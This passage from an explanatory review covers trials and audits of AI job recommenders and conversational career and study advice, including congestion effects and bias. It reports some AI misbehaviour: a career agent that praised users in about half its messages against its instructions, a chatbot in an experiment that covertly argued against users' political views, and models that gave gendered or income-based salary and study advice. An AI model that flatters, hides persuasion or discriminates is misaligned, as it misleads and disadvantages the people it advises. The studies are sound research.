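The Swedish trial shows most clearly how the influence of recommendations shrinks between clicks and employment. Recommendations raised clicks on the suggested jobs by 44% and applications to them by 31%. According to the 2023 draft, they raised the chance that someone ended up working at a recommended workplace by 10%. *How can traditional AI improve search and matching*, whose abstract appears to be a revised version, puts this at 5%. Overall employment rose by less than 1%.

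Part of the reason is that some people applied for recommended jobs instead of jobs they would have found themselves, and so lost the chance of getting those. The additional applications were also less likely to succeed than the ones people gave up. Le Barbanchon and colleagues estimate that with equal success rates, the additional applications would have raised employment in the recommended jobs by about 3%, but the actual increase was 2%.

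In the French data, 100,000 recommendations led to about seven extra hires. About 1,050 of the recommendations prompted an application that the person would not otherwise have sent, and roughly one in 143 of those applications succeeded. Behaghel and colleagues estimated the number of extra applications from hiring records, so the calculation depends on their assumption that a recommended applicant had the same chance of being hired as any other.

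Employers turn down most applicants whatever the software suggests, so a recommender can strongly influence what job seekers do without much affecting whether they find work. A trial that finds no effect on employment therefore does not rule out that the system steers people. In Sweden, vacancies that the system could recommend received about 2% more applications than the others. If a commercial job board sold that advantage to employers, applicants might end up in worse jobs without any change in the number of people in work. Job seekers would be unlikely to notice, and a regulator who looked only at employment would miss it.

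Fewer such steps come between a student's choice of degree and where she ends up. If an assistant persuades her to put a different programme first and her score is high enough, she will usually get a place on it. The shrinking effects in the job trials are therefore weak evidence that course recommenders have little effect on where people end up.

### When many people receive the same suggestion

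Suppose four equally good candidates apply for a job, so each has a 25% chance of getting it. If a system recommends the job to one more equally good candidate and she applies, her chance rises from zero to 20%, and each of the others loses 5 percentage points. If it recommends the job to 16 such people instead of one and they all apply, each of the 20 applicants has a 5% chance. The employer hires one person in every case. Economists call this congestion. A recommendation adds to total employment only if it fills a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, or fills it sooner.

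Ordinary trials can overstate the benefit of job recommendations when applicants compete for the same vacancies. Suppose four people with equal chances apply for one job, and a system recommends it to a fifth. The fifth person's chance of getting the job rises from zero to 20%, while each of the others' chances falls from 25% to 20%. A researcher who compares people who received the recommendation with those who did not will see a large benefit, although the number of jobs has not changed. To detect the problem, researchers have to vary how many people in an area receive advice, or which vacancies a system can recommend.

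Altmann and colleagues varied the share of job seekers who received the advice across Denmark's 98 municipalities. Nobody received it in ten municipalities, a random 60% of job seekers did in 44, and a random 90% did in the other 44. Because people also look for work in neighbouring towns, the researchers calculated the share of advised job seekers in each municipality and the surrounding ones.

In areas where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, people who saw either the suggested occupations or the vacancy count worked and earned 8.5% to 9.5% more over the following year than the comparison group. Seeing the suggested occupations also made people 3.4 percentage points more likely to find a job. Most of the gain disappeared in areas where between half and three-quarters of job seekers received advice, and all of it disappeared where more than three-quarters did.

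The losses fell on people who received the advice. Job seekers in the comparison group did no worse in areas where many others were advised, and may have done slightly better. The application records suggest this happened because people with similar profiles received similar suggestions and competed with each other, which left other occupations less crowded. A national launch would therefore have eliminated the benefit, but would not clearly have left anyone worse off than with no advice.

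There is some reason to be cautious about the size of the gains. The advice moved less than one application in a hundred, which seems very little to raise earnings by 9%. Also, only areas that included or bordered one of the ten municipalities without advice could have a share below half, so this part of the result depends on a limited number of places. In support of the result, unemployed people in those places had not done noticeably better or worse than people elsewhere a year earlier.

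Le Barbanchon and colleagues found much less congestion in Sweden. Users who saw no recommendations applied equally often to vacancies the system could recommend and to those it could not, but they were 1.5% less likely to end up working in the recommendable ones, where they faced more competition. For the last five months, the researchers also withheld recommendations in half of the local job markets they compared. In the other half, they found no significant sign that vacancies without recommendations had lost applicants.

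The design of the two systems may explain much of the difference. The Danish tool drew on a list of only five alternatives for each occupation, so people from the same occupation got much the same suggestions. The Swedish one gave each user a separate list of vacancies and left out the roughly 15% of vacancies that had already received the most clicks. But at most half of users in the Swedish trial received recommendations, so it does not show what would happen if everyone did.

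Operators can plan for congestion. Behaghel and colleagues chose recommendations to maximise total hiring in each area, while limiting how many applicants they sent to any one employer. They also randomly chose some employers to recommend about twice as often as others. Applications seemed less likely to succeed at employers that received more of them, but the estimate is imprecise because so few people acted on the emailed recommendations.

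Another option is to tell job seekers how crowded a vacancy is. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports several large experiments on an online job platform. Showing people which jobs had few or no applicants raised applications to those jobs by 0.9% to 6.4%. Hiding when jobs were posted reduced applications to the least crowded ones by 4.8%, probably because people had used the date to guess how much competition they faced.

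Commercial systems can reach far more people than most of these trials did. Indeed says it has increased its personalised job messages from 1 million to 20 million a day, with explanations written by OpenAI's models. Companies like this test changes constantly, but a test that compares individual users can count it as a success when one user gets a job that another would otherwise have got. Users cannot check for this themselves, because they cannot see how many others received the same suggestion.

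## Trials of conversational AI advice

A job board shows people a list and records what they click on. A chatbot can also ask what they disliked about the list, suggest something else and ask which job they plan to apply for. Researchers have run several trials of this kind of advice since 2025, but most relied on what participants later reported about themselves rather than on official records.

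### What a conversation adds

Suppose a student tells an AI assistant that she likes biology. A search page would list biology degrees. The assistant asks whether she enjoys laboratory work, she says no, and it suggests public health. If it had asked how much she wanted to earn, it might have suggested pharmacy. Follow-up questions help an adviser find out what suits a student, but they also affect which considerations she thinks about, and she is unlikely to notice questions that weren't asked.

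Personalisation means using information about someone to choose what to tell them or how to word it. Advice tailored in either way would feel personal. An assistant might use what a student has told it to find a programme that suits her better than any at the top of a general list. It might also suggest nursing to every student but give each a different reason, citing one student's experience looking after her brother and another's ability in chemistry.

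People may also mistake a friendly reply for an expert opinion. Suppose half of all students' plans are good, and a human adviser praises 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, she praises 45 good ones and 15 bad ones, so a plan she praises has a 75% chance of being good. If an assistant praises half of all plans regardless of quality, a plan it praises still has a 50% chance of being good. A student who gives the assistant's praise the same weight as the adviser's will be too confident in her plan.

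Finally, a person can leave a question on a form blank but may feel obliged to answer one in a conversation. The conference paper *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) cites decades of experiments in which people were polite to computers and answered a question differently when a computer asked it directly. A student who isn't ready to choose might therefore name a degree just to keep the conversation going.

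### Early chatbots for university paperwork

Universities were using chatbots to guide students before generative AI. In 2016 Georgia State University, in Atlanta, tested one called Pounce, which sent newly admitted students text messages about tasks such as applying for financial aid and submitting immunisation records. Pounce used university records to remind students only about tasks they had not finished. It answered their questions with about 250 prepared answers, which grew to more than a thousand, and passed questions it could not answer to staff.

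The trial covered 7,489 admitted students, half of whom received the messages. Among those who had already committed to Georgia State, the messages raised on-time enrolment by 3.3 percentage points and cut the share who failed to turn up by about a fifth. The messages worked better than the national financial aid reminders that Bird and colleagues tested, perhaps because Pounce's messages came from the students' own university and covered only what they still had to do.

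Pounce, Georgia State's chatbot, helped students who had already committed to the university follow through on that choice. Its messages made essentially no difference to students who had not committed. But many of those students had probably already chosen another college, so the result is weak evidence that a chatbot cannot change people's minds.

A longer trial had similarly limited results. Mata, Russell and Page (2026), in *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*, followed two groups of entrants at California State University, Northridge, for four years. The chatbot, which also relied on prepared answers, helped students complete administrative tasks on time but had no detectable effect on their academic performance or on whether they stayed at university.

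### How many people say they follow AI advice

Generative AI can discuss the choice itself. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how people respond when it does. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. In July 2025, each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about it, and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time.

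The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight versions discussed the person's chosen topic and differed in whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete steps, and whether the model could see the person's details and earlier answers. The ninth version, for the control group, discussed a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

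Among people who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the first figure alone is not a measure of steering. The control group's conversations about hobbies were supposed to be casual, but GPT-4o still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange.

As in the American survey about chatbots and college lists, the headline figure includes people who would have done the same thing without advice. Subtracting the control group's figure does not correct for this. The difference of 16 percentage points shows that people were more likely to report acting on advice about a personal problem than on advice about a hobby, but people with a problem already have more reason to act, and some hobby suggestions may be easy to ignore. To measure steering, the researchers would have had to pick an action, such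 as applying for a new job, and compare how many people took it with and without advice.

Self-reports add uncertainty. As Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who says they followed the advice may also have followed only one easy suggestion out of ten. People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than those who had not, but this was just as true in the hobby group. One possible explanation is that some people give more positive answers to every question.

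Participants who discussed careers were less likely to say they had followed the advice than those who discussed health (64.8% compared with 73.0%). The figure for relationships was 70.5%, but the gap between careers and relationships could be due to chance. These figures come from 1,698 participants and should not be compared with the 75.6%. All three are lower than that figure, so the two calculations must have differed in whom they covered or how. Participants chose their own topics, so those who picked careers may already have differed from the others.

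People did not report following advice less often when more was at stake. More than 60% said they followed advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, and so did 62% of those with the most severe problems. This casts some doubt on the idea that people become more sceptical of AI as a choice becomes more serious. But the researchers did not randomly vary the stakes, and a filter removed replies that looked harmful, so the trial does not show whether people would have rejected bad advice.

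The advice had no lasting effect on well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up a few weeks later. That is a short time to judge career advice, though, since a better job might take months to find.

### How much personalisation matters

The same trial gives better evidence on personalisation, because it compares people who discussed the same kinds of problem. When GPT-4o had access to personal information, 77.7% of people said they followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. People may have exaggerated or misremembered how far they followed the advice, but this should affect both figures about equally, so the difference of about 4 points is more trustworthy than either figure. The estimate is still imprecise, with a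 95% interval from about 0.2 to 8 points. Instructing the model to give concrete steps made no reliable difference.

Messages with and without personalisation contained about the same number of suggestions, so the number of suggestions does not explain the effect of personalisation. The personalised advice may have been more useful or may only have seemed so. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in ordinary use, because a commercial assistant may remember dozens of conversations, while theirs had only survey answers.

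In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested memory directly by asking 992 people to discuss relationships with a model once a day for five days. One group's model kept summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, changed over the week mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation.

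The two kinds of personalisation had different effects on how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice, so a rule that treated personalisation as a single feature might not account for those differences. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a study of political persuasion in which tailoring arguments to people had only a small effect compared with changes to the model's training and instructions. On this evidence, a student who consults the same assistant every week may come to rely on it even if it remembers nothing about her.

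### What happened when researchers checked the records

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients at a large public hospital in China access to a chatbot before their appointments. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. In these patients' logs, the chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of the cases where it mentioned them, but usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines.

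The doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. Offering patients the chatbot reduced the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Assuming the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, their prescription rate fell by about 27 points.

This chatbot was an informational system, and a doctor with years of training made the decision. Chen and colleagues think it favoured tests because developers want to avoid liability for recommending a medicine that proves harmful. Developers of a career assistant could have similar reasons to make it favour safe, well-known options, although a hospital trial cannot show whether any career assistant does so. The hospital trial does show that optional advice can change recorded decisions, which the British trial could not show.

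### Talking to an agent and writing alone

People may benefit simply from thinking about their plans, so comparing a chatbot with no help does not show what conversation contributes. Soh and colleagues ran a trial comparing a chatbot with an online survey, and Nepal and colleagues report the results. Over four days, young adults in the United States chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. The researchers randomly assigned some to do this in conversation with an agent based on GPT-4o and the others to answer nearly identical questions in the survey.

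The team ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national sample, of whom 224 finished. In the national study, both groups wrote about 1,400 words each person, so the agent did not simply get people to write more. The table gives the differences between the groups in that study as standardised regression coefficients. These are all small, though they are not quite the same as the standardised effects quoted elsewhere.

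| Outcome | Agent group compared with the writing group |
|---|---|
| Making career commitments | −0.07 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Exploring options in depth | −0.08 |
| Doubt about one's career | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a wide range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

People who talked to the agent therefore ended up a little less settled than people who wrote alone. A student may be better off dropping a plan she had barely thought about, but the programme was meant to help people explore careers and then commit to one, and the form was slightly better at helping them commit. The agent group also finished with a weaker sense of purpose and meaning (−0.08), which is harder to interpret as healthy open-mindedness.

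A British and American trial also found that a chatbot had little advantage over written prompts. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month. One group had no help, a second answered written prompts first, and a third talked to an AI coach called Leon, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.02 with no help, 3.34 with the written prompts and 3.45 with the coach. Only the difference between the coach and no help was statistically significant, with a standardised effect of 0.33.

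People who used the coach set much more specific goals than people who used the written prompts, and felt 0.43 standard deviations more accountable for their progress. Schimpf and colleagues calculate that greater accountability led to more progress, but this finding is weaker than the main comparison because they did not randomly vary accountability. Both trials suggest that much of the benefit comes from working through good questions, which people can also do on paper.

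### Repeated requests for a decision

The trial by Soh and colleagues shows that the agent left people less settled than the form did, but doesn't explain why. Nepal and colleagues looked for an explanation in 17,930 messages from the conversations of 185 people who had talked to the agent in either study. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and language models that largely agreed with them coded the rest.

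The agent in the national study had instructions not to approve of everything automatically and to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised people in 52% of its messages and challenged them in about 1%. It gave praise about half the time whether people were exploring options, describing a problem or typing a few words, and more often (67%) only after they committed to something. This is close to the imagined assistant whose praise carries no information. But the praise may have been harmless, since people who received a lot of it did no worse on any outcome than people who received little.

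Requests for a decision are a more likely explanation. The survey asked for each decision once, but the agent nearly always asked again when people replied without choosing, for example because they wanted to combine two options. This happened in about 175 of the 1,145 requests that people answered. Just over half of those exchanges ended in a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than others, at 3.8 on a five-point scale instead of about 4.3. The agent also included praise or reassurance in 45% of all its requests for a decision, so it often approved of an option while asking the person to choose.

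Participants who received more of these requests reported more doubt about their careers at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt (standardised coefficient 0.25, n = 107). This link is observational because the number of requests was not randomly assigned. Hesitant people drew more requests, and they might have ended up doubtful whatever the agent did. Adjusting for initial doubt only partly solves this problem, since someone can start the week confident and become unsure halfway through.

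There are other reasons to be cautious about this link. It was the only one of 32 such links to survive correction for multiple tests, and the smaller student study found a weaker link that could be due to chance. The researchers had also predicted that people under more pressure would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's opinions, but the data did not clearly support either prediction. However, the link hardly changed when they allowed for how long people spent on the task and how many messages they wrote.

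A new trial could settle this by giving some people an agent that accepts "I don't know" and others an agent that asks again. It would be cheap to run because the agents would differ by only a line or two of instructions.

### Open and hidden persuasion

An assistant can also argue for a position without telling the user that it has been instructed to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. The subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

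For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of basic income whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of these people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion and by 21 points with the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so hidden persuasion may have had no effect on support.

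One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity does not explain the whole difference, because even among people who had a persuasive conversation because of the experiment, the effect was about 0.07, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

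The open and hidden persuasion differed in more than secrecy. In a typical hidden attempt, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an open conversation. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a hidden attempt. A long argument that conceals its purpose might therefore work much better than the brief remarks in this trial. Users noticed even those remarks. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

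Hidden steering could be easier in career advice than in politics. A student who opens a guidance tool has already raised the subject, so every answer can steer her, while a chatbot with a political aim needs a suitable moment to bring up its topic. She may have no firm view to defend, whereas the trial's chatbot argued against opinions that most people already held. Steering is also harder to notice. A remark about basic income looks out of place in a conversation about holiday plans, but a list of colleges looks normal even if one of them has paid to come first.

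Other differences suggest a smaller effect. Changing a degree application is harder than changing a survey answer, because it involves entry requirements, deadlines and perhaps parents. Persuasion can also fade before the student applies. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot presented social media favourably, and the resulting shift in people's attitudes was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. So neither the 1-point effect nor the 21-point effect is a good forecast of a career assistant's influence.

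### What trials under way could settle

Several teams have registered trials of AI advice about education and careers, publishing their plans in advance. As of December 2026, the only findings available from these trials were brief remarks about one small study in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez (2025), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an AI-Based Guidance Tool for Post-Secondary Planning*, planned a trial with 800 school students to compare a neutral chatbot with three warmer ones: a friendly guide, a mentor and a storyteller. The trial reached only 163 students, according to *Correcting Asymmetry of Information* (Polanco-Jimenez and colleagues, 2026), the registration for a follow-up trial. The registration also reports that the warmer versions left students less clear about their plans and that the friendly version reduced dropout from the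 study by 13.5 percentage points. The friendly version may have kept less decided students in the study, which would make its users look less clear on average even if it didn't confuse anyone.

The follow-up has a recruitment target of 525 students in six European countries. It adds a group that chats about summer activities, much like the hobby group in the British trial. The comparison should be more useful this time because everyone will answer the same question about how likely they are to enter higher education. But they will answer it right after the conversation, so the trial will measure intentions, not enrolment.

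*Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2026) describes a planned trial in China in which students rank job offers with or without AI help. The trial counts a ranking as good if it resembles one from an algorithm that matches CVs to job descriptions. A student who put a job first because it was near her family could therefore count as making a worse decision.

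Two German trials will follow students for longer. *Level-Up* involves parents as well as students and assigns whole schools to each version. Over 17 months, it will record when families discuss the student's plans for after leaving school, including whether they do so before or after the student uses the chatbot.

*AI and Study Choice* (Hertweck, 2026) describes the other trial. The researchers plan to recruit 15,000 students who will finish school in 2027. A chatbot will interview all of them about their plans. One group will then be able to ask it questions, a second will also get an overview of the fields they named, and a third will get the overview and a list of specific degree programmes that match their interests. In September 2027, the researchers will find out what the students are studying.

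This design can separate the effect of describing a field from the effect of recommending a programme, which neither of the Chilean website trials could do. If all 15,000 students take part and respond, the trial can estimate differences between groups in the share choosing a given type of degree to within about 2 percentage points. It cannot measure the effect of having a chatbot at all, because every group gets one.

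In *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?*, Kohler (2026) describes a Danish trial that was planned to give about 1,000 applicants a chatbot and send another 1,000 to ug.dk, the national guidance website. The chatbot uses information publicly available on ug.dk, so any difference between the groups beyond chance should come from how applicants get the information. Official records will show which programmes they applied for.

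The trial began in June 2026, less than three weeks before the application deadline, when many applicants had probably made up their minds. Kohler also expected only 5% of invitees to take part. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a typical percentage is about 4 points.

But the records will also show who later drops out. If the chatbot changes where people apply and they drop out no more often than the others, that would suggest it steered them without much harm, at least by this measure. If they drop out more often, the advice will have left some of them worse off, even though nobody had to follow it.

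## What audits and surveys show about systems in use

Students and job seekers are already using these systems while the trials are under way. For now, most of the evidence on everyday use comes from surveys, in which people report what AI did for them, and from audits, in which researchers question a system themselves and compare its answers.

### How many people use AI to choose a college

EAB, the consulting company that ran the American survey mentioned earlier, questioned 5,095 high school students in October and November 2025. According to EAB's *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026), 46% had used AI tools to gather information about colleges, up from 26% that spring. Part of the rise may be seasonal, since many students apply in the autumn.

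In EAB's survey, 34% of the students who answered said that researching colleges with AI had increased their interest in one, and 18% had removed a college from their list because of it. EAB does not state how many students answered these two questions. However, 56% said AI had made their search easier, while only 46% of students had used it to search, so the 56% is probably a share of users only. If the 18% is too, about 8% of all the students removed a college because of AI.

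The survey also produced a more misleading number. Prothero reports that a quarter of students had ruled out a major because of what they found when using AI for research. But EAB had asked whether they were considering a different major "because of advances in AI technology". A student who had never used a chatbot could answer yes if she had given up on computer science because she was worried about jobs in the field.

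Only 7% of students named AI tools among their first two points of contact when looking into a particular college, compared with 40% who named online resources such as college websites and 26% who named search engines. The share who counted AI among their two most trusted sources had more than doubled since the spring but was still only 7%.

EAB later surveyed more than 2,500 parents of American high school students, in April and May 2026 (Education Week, 2026), and 57% had used AI tools to evaluate or compare colleges (EAB, 2026). The survey's clearest finding on influence is that 34% of parents discovered colleges they had not considered before. This suggests that AI added options, although EAB's head of research called it a "gatekeeper" in the college search.

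EAB has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells recruitment services to colleges, including help with appearing in AI answers. In its report, EAB urges colleges to write their websites for AI systems as well as for people. If many colleges do so, an assistant's suggestions may depend partly on which colleges spent the most to be suggested. The student sample was also 72% female, so it does not represent American students as a whole.

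Students can understate AI's influence on them as well as overstate it. A student cannot report that an assistant left out a college she has never heard of, and she may not realise that AI helped to order her search results. A trial avoids both problems because it does not rely on students' own accounts of what influenced them.

### Asking the same question as two different people

In a paired audit, researchers send a system the same request twice, changing only one detail, such as the user's name, gender or nationality. If the answers differ consistently, that detail must be the cause. Economists first used the method on employers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites the classic result that résumés with White-sounding names received more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names.

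Audits of language models need many repetitions, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A model that tells Adam to ask for a salary of $104,000 and Anna to ask for $100,000 might reverse the figures on the next run. If researchers send the request 1,000 times with each name, and the answers have a standard deviation of $20,000, chance will rarely produce an average gap of more than about $1,750. With 40,000 requests for each name, even a gap of $280 would be statistically significant, so in large audits the size of a difference matters more than its statistical significance.

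### Advice on what salary to ask for

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 80,000 requests to four language models. Each request described a candidate negotiating a job offer, and only the first name and pronouns showed whether the candidate was a man or a woman. All four models recommended higher amounts for men than for women. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 0.14 to 0.56 in standardised terms.

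The average gap across the four models, which each received 20,000 requests, was $5,820. Claude accounts for about two-thirds of that average, and the other three had a mean gap of roughly $2,500. In a separate study of 6,000 open-ended requests in which the candidates stated their gender, the gap was $2,408.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. The table shows some of the largest differences.

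| Term of employment | Ranked higher for | How many times higher the odds were |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | Women | 2.3 |
| Parental leave | Women | 2.3 |
| Flexible hours | Women | 1.6 |
| Shares or stock options | Men | 1.6 |
| Help with relocation | Men | 1.6 |
| Salary increases | Men | 1.3 |

Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults which of these terms they associated with caregivers and which with breadwinners. The models mostly gave women the terms associated with caregivers and men those associated with breadwinners, though none of the candidates had mentioned children or said what they wanted.

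One defence of the models is that they predict what people want. If women do value flexibility more on average, this advice would suit many of them. Born and colleagues answer that treating someone who has said nothing about their own wishes according to a group average is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. An assistant can also avoid guessing by asking users what they want.

The audit shows that equally qualified people received different advice, but it has no independent measure of what they should have asked for, so it is unclear whether the men received better advice. Someone who asks for too much may annoy the employer or lose the offer. If employers react worse to women who bargain hard, a lower request might be safer for an individual woman while helping to keep women's pay down overall.

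An earlier audit found similar differences in older models. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) asked four models what salary to request for jobs in Denver, varying the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The models often suggested lower salaries for women than for men, and mostly suggested lower salaries for refugees than for people who called themselves expatriates.

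The same models looked almost unbiased on an exam. When Sorokovikova and colleagues told them to answer multiple-choice questions as a man, a woman or a member of another group, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, even before correction for multiple tests. A developer who ran only the exam would have missed the problem with salary advice.

### Advice on where to study

For *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) collected 243,000 answers from six models. They described a student, with or without a label such as "low-income", and asked the model to choose one of four answers. For plans after graduation, the answers ranged from work in the service industry (1) to a professional career (4).

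When the models had almost no information except the label, they rated low-income students 0.59 points below a student with no label and affluent students 0.39 points above, a gap of nearly one point on a four-point scale. The gap was almost as wide for college recommendations. Some ratings ran against familiar prejudices. The models rated African American girls above the unlabelled student for college, which is the opposite of what research on teachers has tended to find.

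Across all groups, the average gap fell from 0.19 points when descriptions were vague to 0.07 when they included concrete facts such as grades and attendance. One of the two DeepSeek models, however, was still biased even when it had the grades. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a significant overall difference for only one of 14 groups, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest gap between rich and poor students.

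A student who types "I'm from a poor family, where should I apply?" may therefore get worse advice than one who also gives her marks. Designers could reduce this problem by having the assistant ask for marks first. But in the audit, each model had to act as a school counsellor making recommendations about a student, and could reply only with a single letter. That is closer to advising school staff than to advising the student, so the gaps might be different in an ordinary conversation.

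Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, wrote requests from the point of view of 360 imaginary students from 40 countries, who differed in gender and wealth. Each student asked three small open models to recommend three universities for a master's degree. Between 52% and 80% of the suggestions were universities in the United States or Britain, which together have about 19% of the universities in the ranking the researchers used.

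Many real students also want to study in those two countries, so 19% is not necessarily the right share. The differences between students are harder to defend. The universities that one model, Mistral, suggested to poor students scored 41% lower for reputation than those it suggested to rich students, although neither group had mentioned grades. Women and transgender students received many suggestions in social policy even after saying they were studying engineering and had an excellent record.

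India scored zero for representation in all three models, but Shailya and colleagues overstate this result when they describe the country as completely invisible to them. The score multiplies how many of a country's universities a model names by how highly they rank within the country, so a zero on either measure makes the total zero. Llama named one of India's 46 ranked universities. That is still very few, and asking for universities within easy reach of home did not raise India's score. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are far smaller than today's leading systems, so these figures are a poor guide to the recommendations a student would get now.

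### Why audits disagree

People rarely state their gender or income when they ask a question, so Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether models respond to the way people write. They added the same salary question to the end of 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose backgrounds were known, then compared the answers.

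The gaps were just over $400 at most, much smaller than in the other salary audits. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users, but Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Born and colleagues found the opposite in a closely related model of the same size. One likely reason is that a name is a clearer signal than a writing style. The conversations also covered different subjects, whereas a paired audit would vary only gender.

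Neither method is obviously closer to real use, because assistants differ in how much information they have about a user. One that stores earlier conversations may already have her name, sex and family circumstances, while one with no earlier conversations has only the few sentences she has just written.

Some careful audits have found no significant bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes one by Vohra and Ravikiran, who published their plan in advance and varied only the applicants' names in decisions about hiring, lending and medical priority. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as changing the names did. The audit tested decisions about people, not advice to them, but it is a good reason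 not to generalise from one model or one form of question.

A weak audit can also miss bias. In *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland*, Kartholy, Panchal and colleagues (2025) used 75 prompts to test an advising chatbot they had built. Only eight of the prompts disclosed anything about the student's identity. The researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "People from your background typically", found none, and reported a bias rate of 0%. They acknowledge that this search could miss subtler bias.

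A check for offensive language would probably have missed everything that Born and colleagues found. Advising a woman to negotiate parental leave contains no offensive phrase and may be quite sensible. The problem appears only when someone compares it with the advice a man received, and users almost never see each other's answers. User satisfaction is also a weak safeguard. Kartholy and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 200 college students, who often preferred career suggestions that took their gender into account, even when the alternative was fairer and more accurate.

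All these audits measure what a system recommends, not what people do in response, which was hard to establish in the trials of conversational advice. Suppose a model tells women to ask for $2,500 less than men, a third of users change their request to match, and employers grant half of any extra amount requested. Women would then earn on average about $420 a year less because of the advice. With different assumptions, the figure could be close to zero or above $2,000. Percentage raises would also widen any gap in starting pay over time.

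### Austria's career chatbot

Austria's public employment service, AMS, launched a chatbot called the Berufsinfomat on 3 January 2024 to answer questions about jobs and training. It used OpenAI technology, and the head of AMS promised people of all ages quick, fully automated guidance (Previdelli, 2024, *Austria launches new chatbot to help job-seekers*).

Users soon complained that the AMS chatbot gave men and women different suggestions. OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says it recommended science to men and the humanities to women. The day after the launch, the newspaper *Der Standard* blamed AMS for ignoring ChatGPT's known tendency towards prejudice. Three members of parliament, Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits, quoted the newspaper in a formal question to the government, *Inakzeptable Stereotypen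 und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI*. The complaints concerned individual answers, so they don't show how often the chatbot did this.

The minister responsible, Kocher (2024), replied that the chatbot first searched AMS's own databases of occupations and courses, then used OpenAI's model to write an answer from the results. AMS had brought in its department for women in the labour market in December 2023, a month before the launch. The department reported gendered answers, and AMS released the chatbot before the contractor had fixed all of them.

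Drawing on reliable sources had not been enough to prevent biased advice. AMS made its first corrections within days and had reworked the system by 19 January. Kocher describes the method:

1. The developers searched about 140,000 past questions for keywords and found some 5,000 that might have drawn a gender-biased answer.
2. They put together a test set of about 1,000 questions.
3. They built an AI tool that detects when a new question carries this risk, and another that rewrites such a question in a neutral form.
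4. The chatbot now searches the databases with the rewritten question, and further instructions guide how it words the answer.
5. The developers checked the result on 100 to 200 random questions from the gender test set and another 100 to 200 from all questions.

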